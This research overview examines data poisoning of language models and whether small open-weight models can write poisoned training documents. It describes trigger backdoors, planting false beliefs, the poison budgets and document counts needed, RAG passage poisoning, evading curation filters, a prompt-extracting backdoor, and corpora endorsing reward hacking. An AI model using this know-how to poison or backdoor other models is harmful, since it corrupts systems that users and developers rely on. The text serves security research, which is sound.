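# Generating poisoned training documents with small open-weight language models for research on data poisoning

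## Data poisoning and the part a document generator plays in it

Data poisoning is the manipulation of a model's training data so that ordinary training teaches the model something the manipulator chose. The idea predates today's language models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces it in deep neural networks to a 2017 image-recognition experiment, in which researchers added digital stickers to training pictures of stop signs and so caused particular misclassifications. Language models train on text, which another language model can write, so researchers who study the attack often use two models. The generator writes the poisoned documents, which are texts that someone places in training data to cause a behaviour or belief of their choosing. The target model trains on a corpus that contains them.

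### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers split enormous amounts of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), run the tokens through a neural network, and adjust the network's parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. Most of the text comes from the web. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For a chatbot, these are mostly instructions paired with good answers, and the step is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

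Preference training typically follows. Each example is a pair of answers to the same request, and a person or another model has picked the one they prefer. The training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this using a learned score for answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs. Researchers call all training after pretraining "post-training".

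Pretraining datasets are too large for people to read in full. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 100 billion tokens, only about 5% of the corpus they drew from, and they call manual verification of individual documents "virtually impossible" at such sizes. Developers rely instead on data curation software, which extracts the text of each page, drops duplicates, and discards pages that break rules about length, repetition or language, or that a quality classifier scores too low. Stricter rules are not a simple fix because, as Zhang and colleagues note, rule-based filters miss a good deal and can also erase the writing of marginalised groups.

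These filters screen for bad writing, but a poisoned document can be well written. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) inserted biased text into archived web pages and ran them through one openly released filtering pipeline. Of the altered pages that reached the filters, 5.5% passed, compared with 7.2% of such pages with their natural contents. The researchers do not consider this difference significant. The pipeline therefore removed most of the poisoned pages, but for the same reasons it removed most other pages.

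Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and easier to guard, but accounts differ on how well developers guard them. Zhang and colleagues observe that companies often verify their own alignment data by hand, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats post-training data as private and usually safe. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises organisations that collect instruction examples from crowdworkers or open-source contributors and have difficulty vetting those examples. Both accounts can be right because they describe different developers.

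### Early evidence that outsiders could alter web-scale data

For years, researchers studying poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could actually do so.

Carlini and colleagues looked first at image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses with captions. Anyone who downloads such a dataset gets whatever the addresses hold that day, and some of the domains had expired since the lists were made. They calculated that an attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets of this kind.

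Their second case was Wikipedia, which goes into nearly every pretraining corpus. Developers work from periodic snapshots, and a snapshot permanently preserves a bad edit even if a volunteer reverts it soon afterwards. The researchers used eighteen months of edit records to work out how long reversions take, and from that calculated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia documents could still contain a bad edit at the moment of the snapshot.

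Carlini and colleagues estimated that number without making any edits. Their figure assumes that no other defence is in place, and they wrote that limits on the rate of editing and bans on offending addresses would likely keep a real attacker below it. Zhang and colleagues cite the estimate as something the earlier team "demonstrated", and they describe it in terms of tokens rather than documents. They then multiply it by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the data behind OLMo, an open research model, to get up to 0.27% of a whole training set. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer collection, for which the same multiplication gives roughly 0.004%. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the second counts documents, but the drop is large.

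Even a small share of poisoned text can do harm, however. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents of program-generated gibberish were enough to make models of every size they tried produce nonsense in response to a trigger. Attackers can also use sites other than Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues estimate that text which outsiders contribute to ordinary web pages would end up in training data in about 0.13% of attempts. They simulated every step without touching live sites, and other developers' pipelines may filter more or less.

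The 2023 weaknesses have been partly fixed. Six of the affected image datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which show whether an image has changed. The researchers told Wikimedia about the snapshot problem before publishing. They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the lapsed addresses to poison a dataset, and found none.

### Backdoors and belief manipulation

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines data poisoning as manipulation of training data that leads standard learning procedures to inadvertently optimise an adversary's objective. The word "standard" matters because Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim uses their own methods to train on bad data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Document generators matter mainly to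 data poisoning, where the documents are the attacker's only means of influence.

A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Souly and colleagues studied a harmless backdoor by continuing the pretraining of a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, on a mixture of clean and poisoned samples. The model learned to switch from English to German only after the trigger.

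Belief manipulation changes the claims and preferences in a model's answers to every user, without a trigger. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the poisoned documents were short dialogues in which the assistant always said that California is larger than Texas. After post-training on clean data, their 7-billion-parameter model still answered that Texas was smaller, and gave false areas in square miles to support it.

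A backdoor is harder to notice than a false belief because ordinary tests will miss it unless the tester happens to know the trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that without the trigger, their gibberish-producing models wrote text as fluent as that of clean models. Anyone who thinks to ask about Texas, however, can discover a model's false belief about the state. The two kinds of poisoning can overlap. Hu and colleagues had a generator write ordinary-looking prose that states a rule about what a model should do when a certain cue appears. The target model acquires something close to a belief that works as a backdoor.

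### What the attacker can do, and what counts as success

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do, knows and wants. Zhang and colleagues give a typical one for pretraining. The attacker may insert documents with any content, up to a budget, the poison rate:

poison rate = tokens in poisoned documents ÷ all training tokens

The attacker can usually poison up to 0.1% of the training tokens, or a billion in every trillion. The poisoned documents appear at random positions in the corpus. The attacker does not know the target model's architecture or its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and has no control over post-training. Hu and colleagues keep the 0.1% limit but assume the attacker also does not know the clean data mixture, the optimisation settings, or any detail of deployment, including the format in which the finished model will receive a conversation.

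Papers differ in how much power they assume the attacker has. Souly and colleagues assume the attacker controls a fixed number of training documents rather than a share of the corpus. Graf and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who cannot even be sure that a given text will reach the corpus. At the other end of the range, Fendley and colleagues note that many papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test an attack against it beforehand.

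When an attacker lacks information about the target model, the generator has to produce documents that cover many possibilities. Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker would not know the target's conversation format, so they wrapped one set of their poisoned dialogues in 32 public formats and deliberately left out the one the target would use.

Success has several parts, and a high score on one of them can hide a failure on another. For the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues measured three things:

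- attack success rate, the share of outputs that switch language when the trigger is present;
- clean accuracy, the share that stay in English when it is absent;
- near-trigger accuracy, the share that stay in English when the input contains something similar to the trigger but distinct from it.

The counting rule also affects reported success rates. Hu and colleagues sample 32 outputs for each prompt and record a success if any of them shows the planted behaviour. They argue that this is justified because an attacker gets many tries, but it gives higher rates than scoring each output separately.

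Belief manipulation needs a different measure, the change from an otherwise identical clean model, because even a clean model will favour the attacker's answer some of the time. Graf and colleagues used hand-written texts at a poison rate of 0.1% and found that a 1.3-billion-parameter model moved 19.0 percentage points towards the attacker's preferred brand after pretraining. Only 2.6 points of that shift remained after clean fine-tuning.

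That drop concerns persistence, or how well the effect survives later training, and the evidence on this is mixed. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models generally kept less of the bias. Hu and colleagues, who generated their documents with Anthropic's hosted model Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the reverse for their backdoor, which lasted through three rounds of post-training and was strongest in the largest model. The two studies used different documents, planted behaviours and scoring, so neither refutes the other. Still, an effect size means little without the stage of training at which it was measured.

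### Three jobs for a model in one study

Besides a generator and a target, a poisoning experiment usually has a judge, a model or simpler program that scores the target's output. Zhang and colleagues used all three. GPT-4o, a hosted model from OpenAI, wrote the prompts and answers for their belief experiments. The targets were models of up to 7 billion parameters, built to the OLMo design and trained from scratch. For the backdoor that produces gibberish, the judge was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers used it to compute each output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. They counted any output with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish, meaning that the geometric mean of its token probabilities was below 1%.

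Who did what varies a good deal, even within one paper:

| Study and planted behaviour | Source of the documents | Target model | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, biased comparisons | GPT-4o | OLMo designs, 604 million to 7 billion parameters | Probabilities the target gives to rival answers |
| Zhang and colleagues, gibberish on a trigger | A program that draws random characters | The same designs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
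| Souly and colleagues, compliance with harmful requests on a trigger | Language models with their refusals bypassed | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a repeat on GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o |
| Hu and colleagues, an unwanted action on a trigger | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 designs, 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | A text-matching rule, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a check |
| Graf and colleagues, biased comparisons | People, by hand | Designs similar to Olmo 3, 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters | Probabilities the target gives to rival answers |

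Small open-weight models can do all three jobs. The table lists them as targets and as a judge, but no row names one as the author of the documents. Evidence that poisoning works on small open models does not show that they can write the poisoned documents, because absorbing text and composing it are different abilities.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can modify it in ways the original developer would not welcome, such as turning it into a so-called uncensored model, which rarely refuses a request. A hosted model like GPT-4o stays on its owner's servers, and users send it requests under the owner's terms. Some open-weight developers release much more than the parameters. Pythia, for example, comes with its training code and copies saved at many points in training, so Souly and colleagues could resume its training from halfway through.

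Here, "small" means having up to about 15 billion parameters, which allows a model to run on one graphics processor. At two bytes per parameter, a common way of storing them, 15 billion parameters take up 30 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre card. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to 7.5 gigabytes, which fits on many gaming cards. The limit is a convention, since compression lets larger models run on the same hardware, cards gain memory over time, and model behaviour doesn't change abruptly at 15 billion parameters. What counts as small has also changed within the field. Zhang and colleagues describe the targets of early poisoning attacks as small by current standards. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study, at 13 billion parameters, is small under the definition used here, although it was part of the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning up to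 that time.

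## Which poisoned documents need a language model to write them

Whether a researcher needs a language model to write poisoned documents depends on what the target model has to learn. Random noise can teach it to fail when it sees a trigger, but teaching it a new fact takes readable text, and possibly a lot of it. No language model wrote the poisoned documents in two of the five experiments in the table above, or the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor.

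### Five ways to make a poisoned document

Suppose a researcher wants a target model to believe that Harrow Quay, an invented town, holds its market on Tuesdays.

The simplest poisoned documents contain random text. A program draws characters or tokens at random and places them after a trigger, and the target model learns to produce nonsense when the trigger appears. Random text contains no information about Harrow Quay or anything else, so it cannot teach the model much more than that. Using a language model to write these documents has no benefit and might give worse results, because language models learn to write probable text and these documents need improbable text. Programs can also calculate unusual text. Souly and colleagues describe a method by Bouaziz and colleagues that uses gradients, which training software uses to adjust a model, to plant a response to a prompt that never appears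 in the corpus. That method needs a model for the calculation, but the model does not have to write anything.

Researchers can also edit real text. For their language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues put the trigger at a random point in a natural document and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German version from Google's translation service. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which models how the effect grows with the amount of poison, also uses gibberish and translation, this time into French. Copying, translating and swapping names do not require a generator. A program could swap "Harrow Quay" and "Tuesday" into articles about real market towns, although the rest of each article would often describe somewhere else. A generator is more useful when the edit has to change what a whole passage claims. *RAGuard* (2026), a study of defences for systems that look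 up their answers, used a language model to rewrite passages containing correct answers into poisoned ones.

Sometimes suitable text already exists. Safety researchers have collected harmful requests along with good and bad answers to them, and Zhang and colleagues took poisoned dialogues from one such public dataset, HH-RLHF. A generator is useful when the existing data runs out or does not cover the planted behaviour, as with the market in Harrow Quay, which no dataset mentions.

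A templated dialogue is usually a question and a short reply, with only some of the words changing from one copy to the next, so a short program could produce hundreds of exchanges about the market. If the exchanges need to differ in substance, people can write them. Graf and colleagues wrote 60 by hand for each of three brand comparisons, varying the reason for the preference from safety to cost to comfort, though a generator would have saved them some work.

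A language model is most useful for writing free prose. Documents about Harrow Quay might include a council notice, a bus timetable with extra services on Tuesdays, and a visitor's complaint about parking on market day. Each has to suit its genre and agree with the others about the market, but share little of their wording. Templates cannot do this well, and a person can write only a limited number of these documents.

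### Four planted behaviours, one with generated text

Zhang and colleagues tested several of these kinds of document under the same conditions. They trained models of 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with a separate set of models for each attack. The poison rate was 0.1%, and all the poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chat models. The researchers then put every model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO on clean data, and called an effect persistent if the poisoned model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

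| Planted behaviour | Source of the text | Effect after fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish on a trigger | A program that wrote 256 random bytes per reply | Gibberish in up to 100% of outputs with the trigger |
| Repeating the user's prompt on a trigger | Questions from a public dataset, copied into the reply | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests on a trigger | Requests and unsafe replies from HH-RLHF | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
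| Favouring a chosen product or false fact, with no trigger | GPT-4o | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

The prompt-repeating attack could expose a company's private instructions to its chatbot, because those instructions are part of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the prompt the model repeated in the best of ten outputs, and compared this with how much a hand-written request could extract from an unpoisoned model. The backdoor extracted more than the hand-written request from models above 1 billion parameters, but less from the smallest model.

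Only the belief attack used a language model to write its poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues picked 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things that can be compared factually, such as two mountains by height. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one reply favouring the planted answer and one favouring the alternative. The poisoned documents used 40 questions per pair with their planted replies, for a total of 4,000 different dialogues. The other ten questions were for testing. The attack succeeded on a test question if the target model gave the planted reply a higher probability than the alternative.

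The example reply that Zhang and colleagues print is a single sentence that reuses most of the question's wording, so it is closer to templated dialogue than to free prose. Graf and colleagues later produced the same kind of shifts with text they wrote themselves. Neither team compared generated documents with hand-written ones, so there is evidence that GPT-4o's text was good enough for this attack, but none that the attack needed a language model.

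The failure of the harmful-request backdoor is harder to interpret. In a 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the backdoor did not persist through standard safety training, which suggests that the training had removed it. The version published in 2025 instead reports that even before safety training, the poisoned models could not reliably produce a coherent answer to a harmful request, and that their output was often incoherent when the trigger was present. Their short training had also left the models weak. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of the same size. Better documents, a higher poison rate, or a more capable target might have helped, but the experiment cannot show which.

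### How few documents a simple backdoor takes

Souly and colleagues reused the gibberish backdoor and asked how many poisoned documents an attacker needs, rather than what share of the corpus. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. The largest model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of data. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations with three different random seeds, which produced 72 models.

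A program assembled every poisoned document from up to 1,000 characters of a real text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers measured how much adding the trigger to 300 ordinary passages raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the backdoor failed at every size with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

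Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published curves for each model size that show the effect varied in strength. With 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model was the last to pick up the backdoor and finished with a rise of about 240, while the two largest models reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished close together. The number of documents needed to plant the backdoor at all therefore stays nearly constant across model sizes, even though the strength of the effect can differ.

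Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments covered only two simple behaviours, writing gibberish and switching to German, because both are visible immediately after pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained will normally continue a harmful text with more harmful text, so a backdoor that makes it do this can't be detected until safety training has taught it to refuse. The team did plant compliance with harmful requests during fine-tuning, using answers from language models, but those experiments provide little evidence about pretraining. Anthropic accepts that the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as writing vulnerable code. Hu and colleagues add that the earlier pretraining studies all tested what a chatbot writes, not what an AI agent does.

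The evidence that these backdoors last is also weak. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly. German output was a stand-in for harmful output, so they imitated safety training by fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. This fine-tuning directly targeted the planted behaviour, so ordinary fine-tuning might do less. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training. It did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, even at a poison rate of 0.001%, but that rate amounts to 1 million poisoned tokens, more than twice as many as the 250 documents contain.

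### How much text a generator would have to supply

The two studies suggest very different workloads for a generator. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, so their smallest successful set contains

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues' poison rate requires

0.1% × 100 billion tokens = 100 million tokens,

which is about 238 times as much.

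Almost any generator could supply 420,000 tokens. That takes 250 requests if each one yields a full document, and a researcher could read every document and replace the poor ones. At the same average length, 100 million tokens would take about 59,500 documents. That is too many to read, so the generator has to be cheap to run, reliable without supervision, and able to keep finding new ways to make the same point. At a fixed poison rate, the number of tokens needed also grows with the corpus. A rate of 0.1% in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, 619 times as many as the 250 documents contain.

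However, the two amounts are not directly comparable, because Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough, whereas 0.1% is the budget that Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker. For the gibberish attack, which both teams tested, the results are fairly close. Zhang and colleagues tried four poison rates and report clear effects at all but the lowest, which puts the minimum between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' minimum lies between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents). Neither team looked for a minimum for the belief attack, the one attack for which a generator wrote the text.

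The average length of 1,680 tokens is also specific to gibberish documents, and a readable article could easily be shorter or longer. Souly and colleagues' recipe should produce documents about half that long. Theirs were probably longer because they drew random tokens from one tokenizer's vocabulary and the target model's tokenizer split them into smaller pieces.

A poisoned document can appear in the corpus many times, so a generator may have to write far less than the poison rate suggests. GPT-4o's 4,000 short dialogues come to 200,000 tokens at a generous 50 tokens each, so filling a budget of 100 million tokens would mean using each dialogue about 500 times. On this estimate, GPT-4o wrote less text than the 250 gibberish documents contain. Graf and colleagues relied even more on repetition, using 40 hand-written exchanges in each experiment. Their largest model trained on about 52 billion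 tokens, so at a poison rate of 0.1%, and again assuming 50 tokens each, every exchange would appear about 26,000 times.

A researcher who controls the corpus can easily repeat documents on this scale. An outsider's documents have to get through data curation, which checks for duplicates, among other things. Researchers imitating such an attacker therefore need many documents that differ from one another, as do researchers testing whether a model learns a claim or merely memorises a sentence. The main reason to use a generator is to get this variety, since a researcher who only needs copies can produce any amount of poisoned data from a few pages of text.

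Poisoned text may also be more effective when it is divided among many documents. In the German-switching experiments, models needed more poisoned samples in total when many of them arrived in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes between two parameter updates. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If they are right, many short documents spread across the corpus would be more effective than the same text in one place. That would limit what an attacker could gain by lengthening a single web page in the training data, which Anthropic remarks is always possible.

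### Documents written to be looked up

Some poisoned documents target retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) rather than training. In RAG, a program called a retriever searches a collection of texts for the few that best match a user's question, and the model reads them before it answers. Anyone who can add false texts to the collection may be able to change the answer. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defending RAG systems, states that the attack requires only access to the collection.

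*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) identifies two conditions that a poisoned text has to meet. The retriever must select it, and the model must give the planted answer after reading it. A separate part of the text meets each condition. The first part resembles the question, and in the simplest version it is the question itself. The second part is a passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supports the false answer. For Harrow Quay, that would be a sentence or two about the Tuesday market. The researchers tested each passage by giving it to a model along with the question, and asked GPT-4 for another if the model did not give the planted answer. On average this took fewer than three attempts.

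They tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three public question sets, adding five poisoned texts per question to collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. A system built on Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer to 97% of the questions from one set, Natural Questions. When the poisoned texts contained only the question, the retriever found all of them, but only 3% of the answers changed. GPT-4's passages without the question changed only 69% of the answers, because the retriever missed about half of them. On another set, HotpotQA, the passages alone changed every answer.

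Zou and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with weaker generators, including two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. They gave these models two worked examples in the prompt to make up for their lower ability. The table gives the share of questions that received the planted answer when the attacker had no access to the retriever.

| Generator | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
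|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Vicuna-7B | 95% | 98% | 90% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92% | 96% | 79% |

This is direct evidence that small open-weight models can write one kind of effective poisoned text. On each set of 100 questions, the results for GPT-4 and Vicuna-7B differed by only one or two questions. Llama-2-7B did noticeably worse on MS-MARCO, partly because the retriever found fewer of its texts. But the task was easy, since each passage was about 30 words long and had to support one short answer to one known question, and the generator could try again whenever a passage failed the check.

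The attack also benefited from the number of planted texts, since Zou and colleagues planted five per question and the system read five. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that PoisonedRAG works only when the false texts outnumber those containing the correct answer. That is somewhat too strong, since Zou and colleagues found that success increased with the number of poisoned texts among the five rather than appearing suddenly once they formed a majority. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' own attack uses one text per question, and its two versions show what a language model adds. In one, a program fills in a template, which works for the exact question but fails when a user asks about the same fact in another way. In the other, a language model turns the filled template into a connected statement, which also works for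 related questions.

None of this shows that the same texts would work as training data. In retrieval, the model reads a text alongside only a handful of others, immediately before answering, and the retriever has already matched it to the question. In pretraining, the five texts for one question would add up to a few hundred tokens among many billions, and any effect would then have to persist through further training. Souly and colleagues could not plant even a gibberish backdoor with 100 much longer documents. Planting a false fact may take a different minimum number of documents, but that number can't be inferred from Zou and colleagues' success rates, because they trained no model on their texts.

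Success in training doesn't predict success in retrieval either. Zou and colleagues tested an older attack that plants strings of random characters, adjusted so that the retriever will select them. The retriever found nearly all of these strings on Natural Questions, but only 1% of the answers changed to the one the attacker wanted. Random text works as training data because the attacker wants the model to produce nonsense, but text must be readable to support a particular answer.

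An experiment in *Believe It or Not* (2025) suggests that selecting training documents by whether they persuade a model that reads them, as in Zou and colleagues' quick check, would discard documents that work. The researchers added a notice to their training documents stating that the contents were false and had been inserted to mislead language models. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily spotted the notice and recognised the contents as false. Training on the same documents still changed the target model's beliefs. The notice weakened the effect for outlandish claims but made little or no difference for plausible ones.

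## Why researchers choose a small open-weight generator, and what published studies used

Zou and colleagues tried small open models for generating retrieval passages rather than training documents. Researchers who need training documents might choose such a model because it may cost less than a hosted one, its parameters stay the same between experiments, and no company can withdraw it. They can also keep harmful text on their own computers, and an attacker with little money might plausibly use a similar model. Many published experiments, however, used text from other sources.

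### Where published studies got their documents

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied whether a model's behaviour depends on how its pretraining data portrays AI systems. They generated 14.9 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, in which an AI system behaves well or badly in a difficult situation. Before post-training, the documents shifted the behaviour of their 6.9-billion-parameter models in the expected direction. Two of the six generators count as small open models here: Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B v2 and ServiceNow's Apriel 1.6 15B Thinker. The others were two open Olmo models with 32 billion parameters and two hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

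It is unclear how much of the text those two wrote. The main part of the paper attributes the 11 billion tokens to all six models, but an appendix on document generation names only the hosted pair and gives the price of about 1 billion tokens. If the hosted pair wrote only that billion, the open models wrote the other 10 billion. Tice and colleagues also pooled the documents, so their results can't show what a 12-billion-parameter generator would have achieved alone.

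*Phantom Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned fine-tuning data, used a small open generator, Google's Gemma-3-12B, as well as the hosted GPT-4.1.

Other teams relied on hosted models. Hu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write all of their documents, up to 100 million tokens. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate ideas for documents and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write roughly 56,000 documents, which presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task) as acceptable. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) trained models to insert a chosen word, such as the name of a country, into poems and stories. GPT-4o wrote the ten poisoned examples for each experiment, and a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, scored how natural they sounded.

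In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) used GPT-5 more narrowly, to generate a plausible wrong answer to each of a set of factual questions. They checked these answers by hand, then expanded each pair of right and wrong answers into many statements in different styles.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used templates instead of a prose generator to state, for example, that Berlin is the capital of France. After training on 1,000 statements about each chosen country, the eight target models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. The study also used a guessing game in which a fixed program tried to identify the capital from a model's yes-or-no answers. The program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often when the model had been trained on false statements than when it had been trained on true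 ones. Templates are therefore enough to change a direct answer. More varied documents might affect decisions more strongly, but this experiment compared false templates only with true ones.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) ran their gradient method on their own small models, which had 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The method requires access to a model's parameters, which a hosted service does not give. But it produces no prose, so it is not evidence that a small model can write a convincing article.

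| Study | Source of the text | Open or hosted | Kind of document | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Nemotron 12B, Apriel 15B, two Olmo 32B models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Four open, two hosted | Articles, stories and other prose about AI behaviour | 11 billion tokens |
| *Phantom Transfer* | Gemma-3-12B, GPT-4.1 | One open, one hosted | Replies to prompts | Usually the whole fine-tuning set |
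| Jose and Stastny | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Hosted | Prose defending reward hacking | 200 million tokens |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hosted | Technical prose and dialogues | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o, for the belief attack | Hosted | Short dialogues | 4,000 dialogues |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4o | Hosted | Poems and stories | 3,000 tokens |
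| Churina and colleagues | GPT-5, for the false answers | Hosted | Factual statements in several styles | 147,884 items, true and false |
| Souly and colleagues | A program, for the gibberish attack | No generator | Real text followed by random tokens | 420,000 tokens |
| Graf and colleagues | People | No generator | Short exchanges | 60 per comparison |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Templates | No generator | Single false statements | 1,000 per fact |
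| Bouaziz and colleagues | Gradient search on models of up to 1.4B | The team's own models | Unreadable token sequences | 16,384 tokens per secret, then repeated |

The table covers only part of the field, so it can't show how rare small open-weight generators are. Only its first two rows include small open-weight models that wrote training text.

The teams give little reason for choosing one generator over another when they describe how they made their documents. Jose and Stastny followed the process in *Believe It or Not*, so their choice partly reflects precedent. Sun and colleagues observe that writing the examples costs almost nothing compared with training. This explains why an attacker could afford to polish them, but it isn't a reason to use GPT-4o for the polishing.

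### What a corpus costs

Cost is the easiest reason to check. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for roughly 1 billion tokens from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used batch services, which work through large jobs in bulk instead of replying immediately. Their price comes to 50 cents per million tokens. A researcher who rents a graphics processor pays by the hour instead, so the cost of the text depends on how fast the model writes:

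cost per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ millions of tokens written per hour

Suppose a processor rents for $2 an hour. To match the hosted price, it would have to produce 4 million tokens an hour, or about 1,111 a second. The required speed rises in proportion to the rent.

A small model that writes one document at a time can't reach that speed, because the processor has to read every parameter from memory to produce each token. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre card, can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second, which limits the model to about 209 tokens a second. Writing many documents at once is much more efficient, because the processor can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. With 32 documents, the limit rises to about 6,700 tokens a second, although other work keeps the real speed lower.

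| Tokens per second | Time to write 1 billion tokens | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,389 hours | $2,778 |
| 1,111 | 250 hours | $500 |
| 5,000 | 56 hours | $111 |

A small open model can therefore be several times cheaper than the hosted pair or several times more expensive, depending on how well the researcher sets it up. The table also assumes that every document is usable. If all of the hosted text is usable, a researcher generating 5,000 tokens a second could discard 78% of the small model's text before its cost per usable token matched the hosted price. At 1,111 tokens a second, the costs are already equal, so discarding any text would make the small model more expensive.

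For most experiments, neither bill is large. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents for each fact it implanted by standard synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated documents that treat a claim as true. At about 736 tokens each, the average in Tice and colleagues' corpus, those documents would contain 7.4 million tokens and cost $3.68 at the hosted price. At the same price, Hu and colleagues' largest corpus would cost $50 and Jose and Stastny's would cost $100, though both teams used Claude models, which may cost more. Sun and colleagues' ten examples would cost a fraction of a cent.

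Pretraining costs far more than generating the poisoned text. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of H100 time, or $40,000 at the assumed rental price. Each run with synthetic documents included 5.5 billion tokens of them, which would cost $2,750 to generate at the hosted price. A free generator would have cut the combined cost by only about 6%.

Cost is therefore a weak reason to choose a small open model, unless the researcher needs billions of tokens or already has an idle processor. Tice and colleagues may have been in that position, since a supercomputing centre in Bristol gave them access to its machines.

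### A generator that stays the same

A saved copy of an open-weight model will not change. Some providers of hosted models offer dated versions, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, which protect an experiment against silent updates but last only as long as the provider keeps serving them. A researcher who wants to extend a study several years later is therefore much more likely to still have the same generator if it was an open model.

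Keeping the model files does not guarantee the same documents, however. Generators choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choices are. To repeat a run, a second team also needs the prompts, the temperature, the random seed, the software version and the method of compression. Even then, tiny differences in arithmetic between two processors can change one word, and the rest of the document may then differ. The second team would probably get a similar corpus, but it might not be identical.

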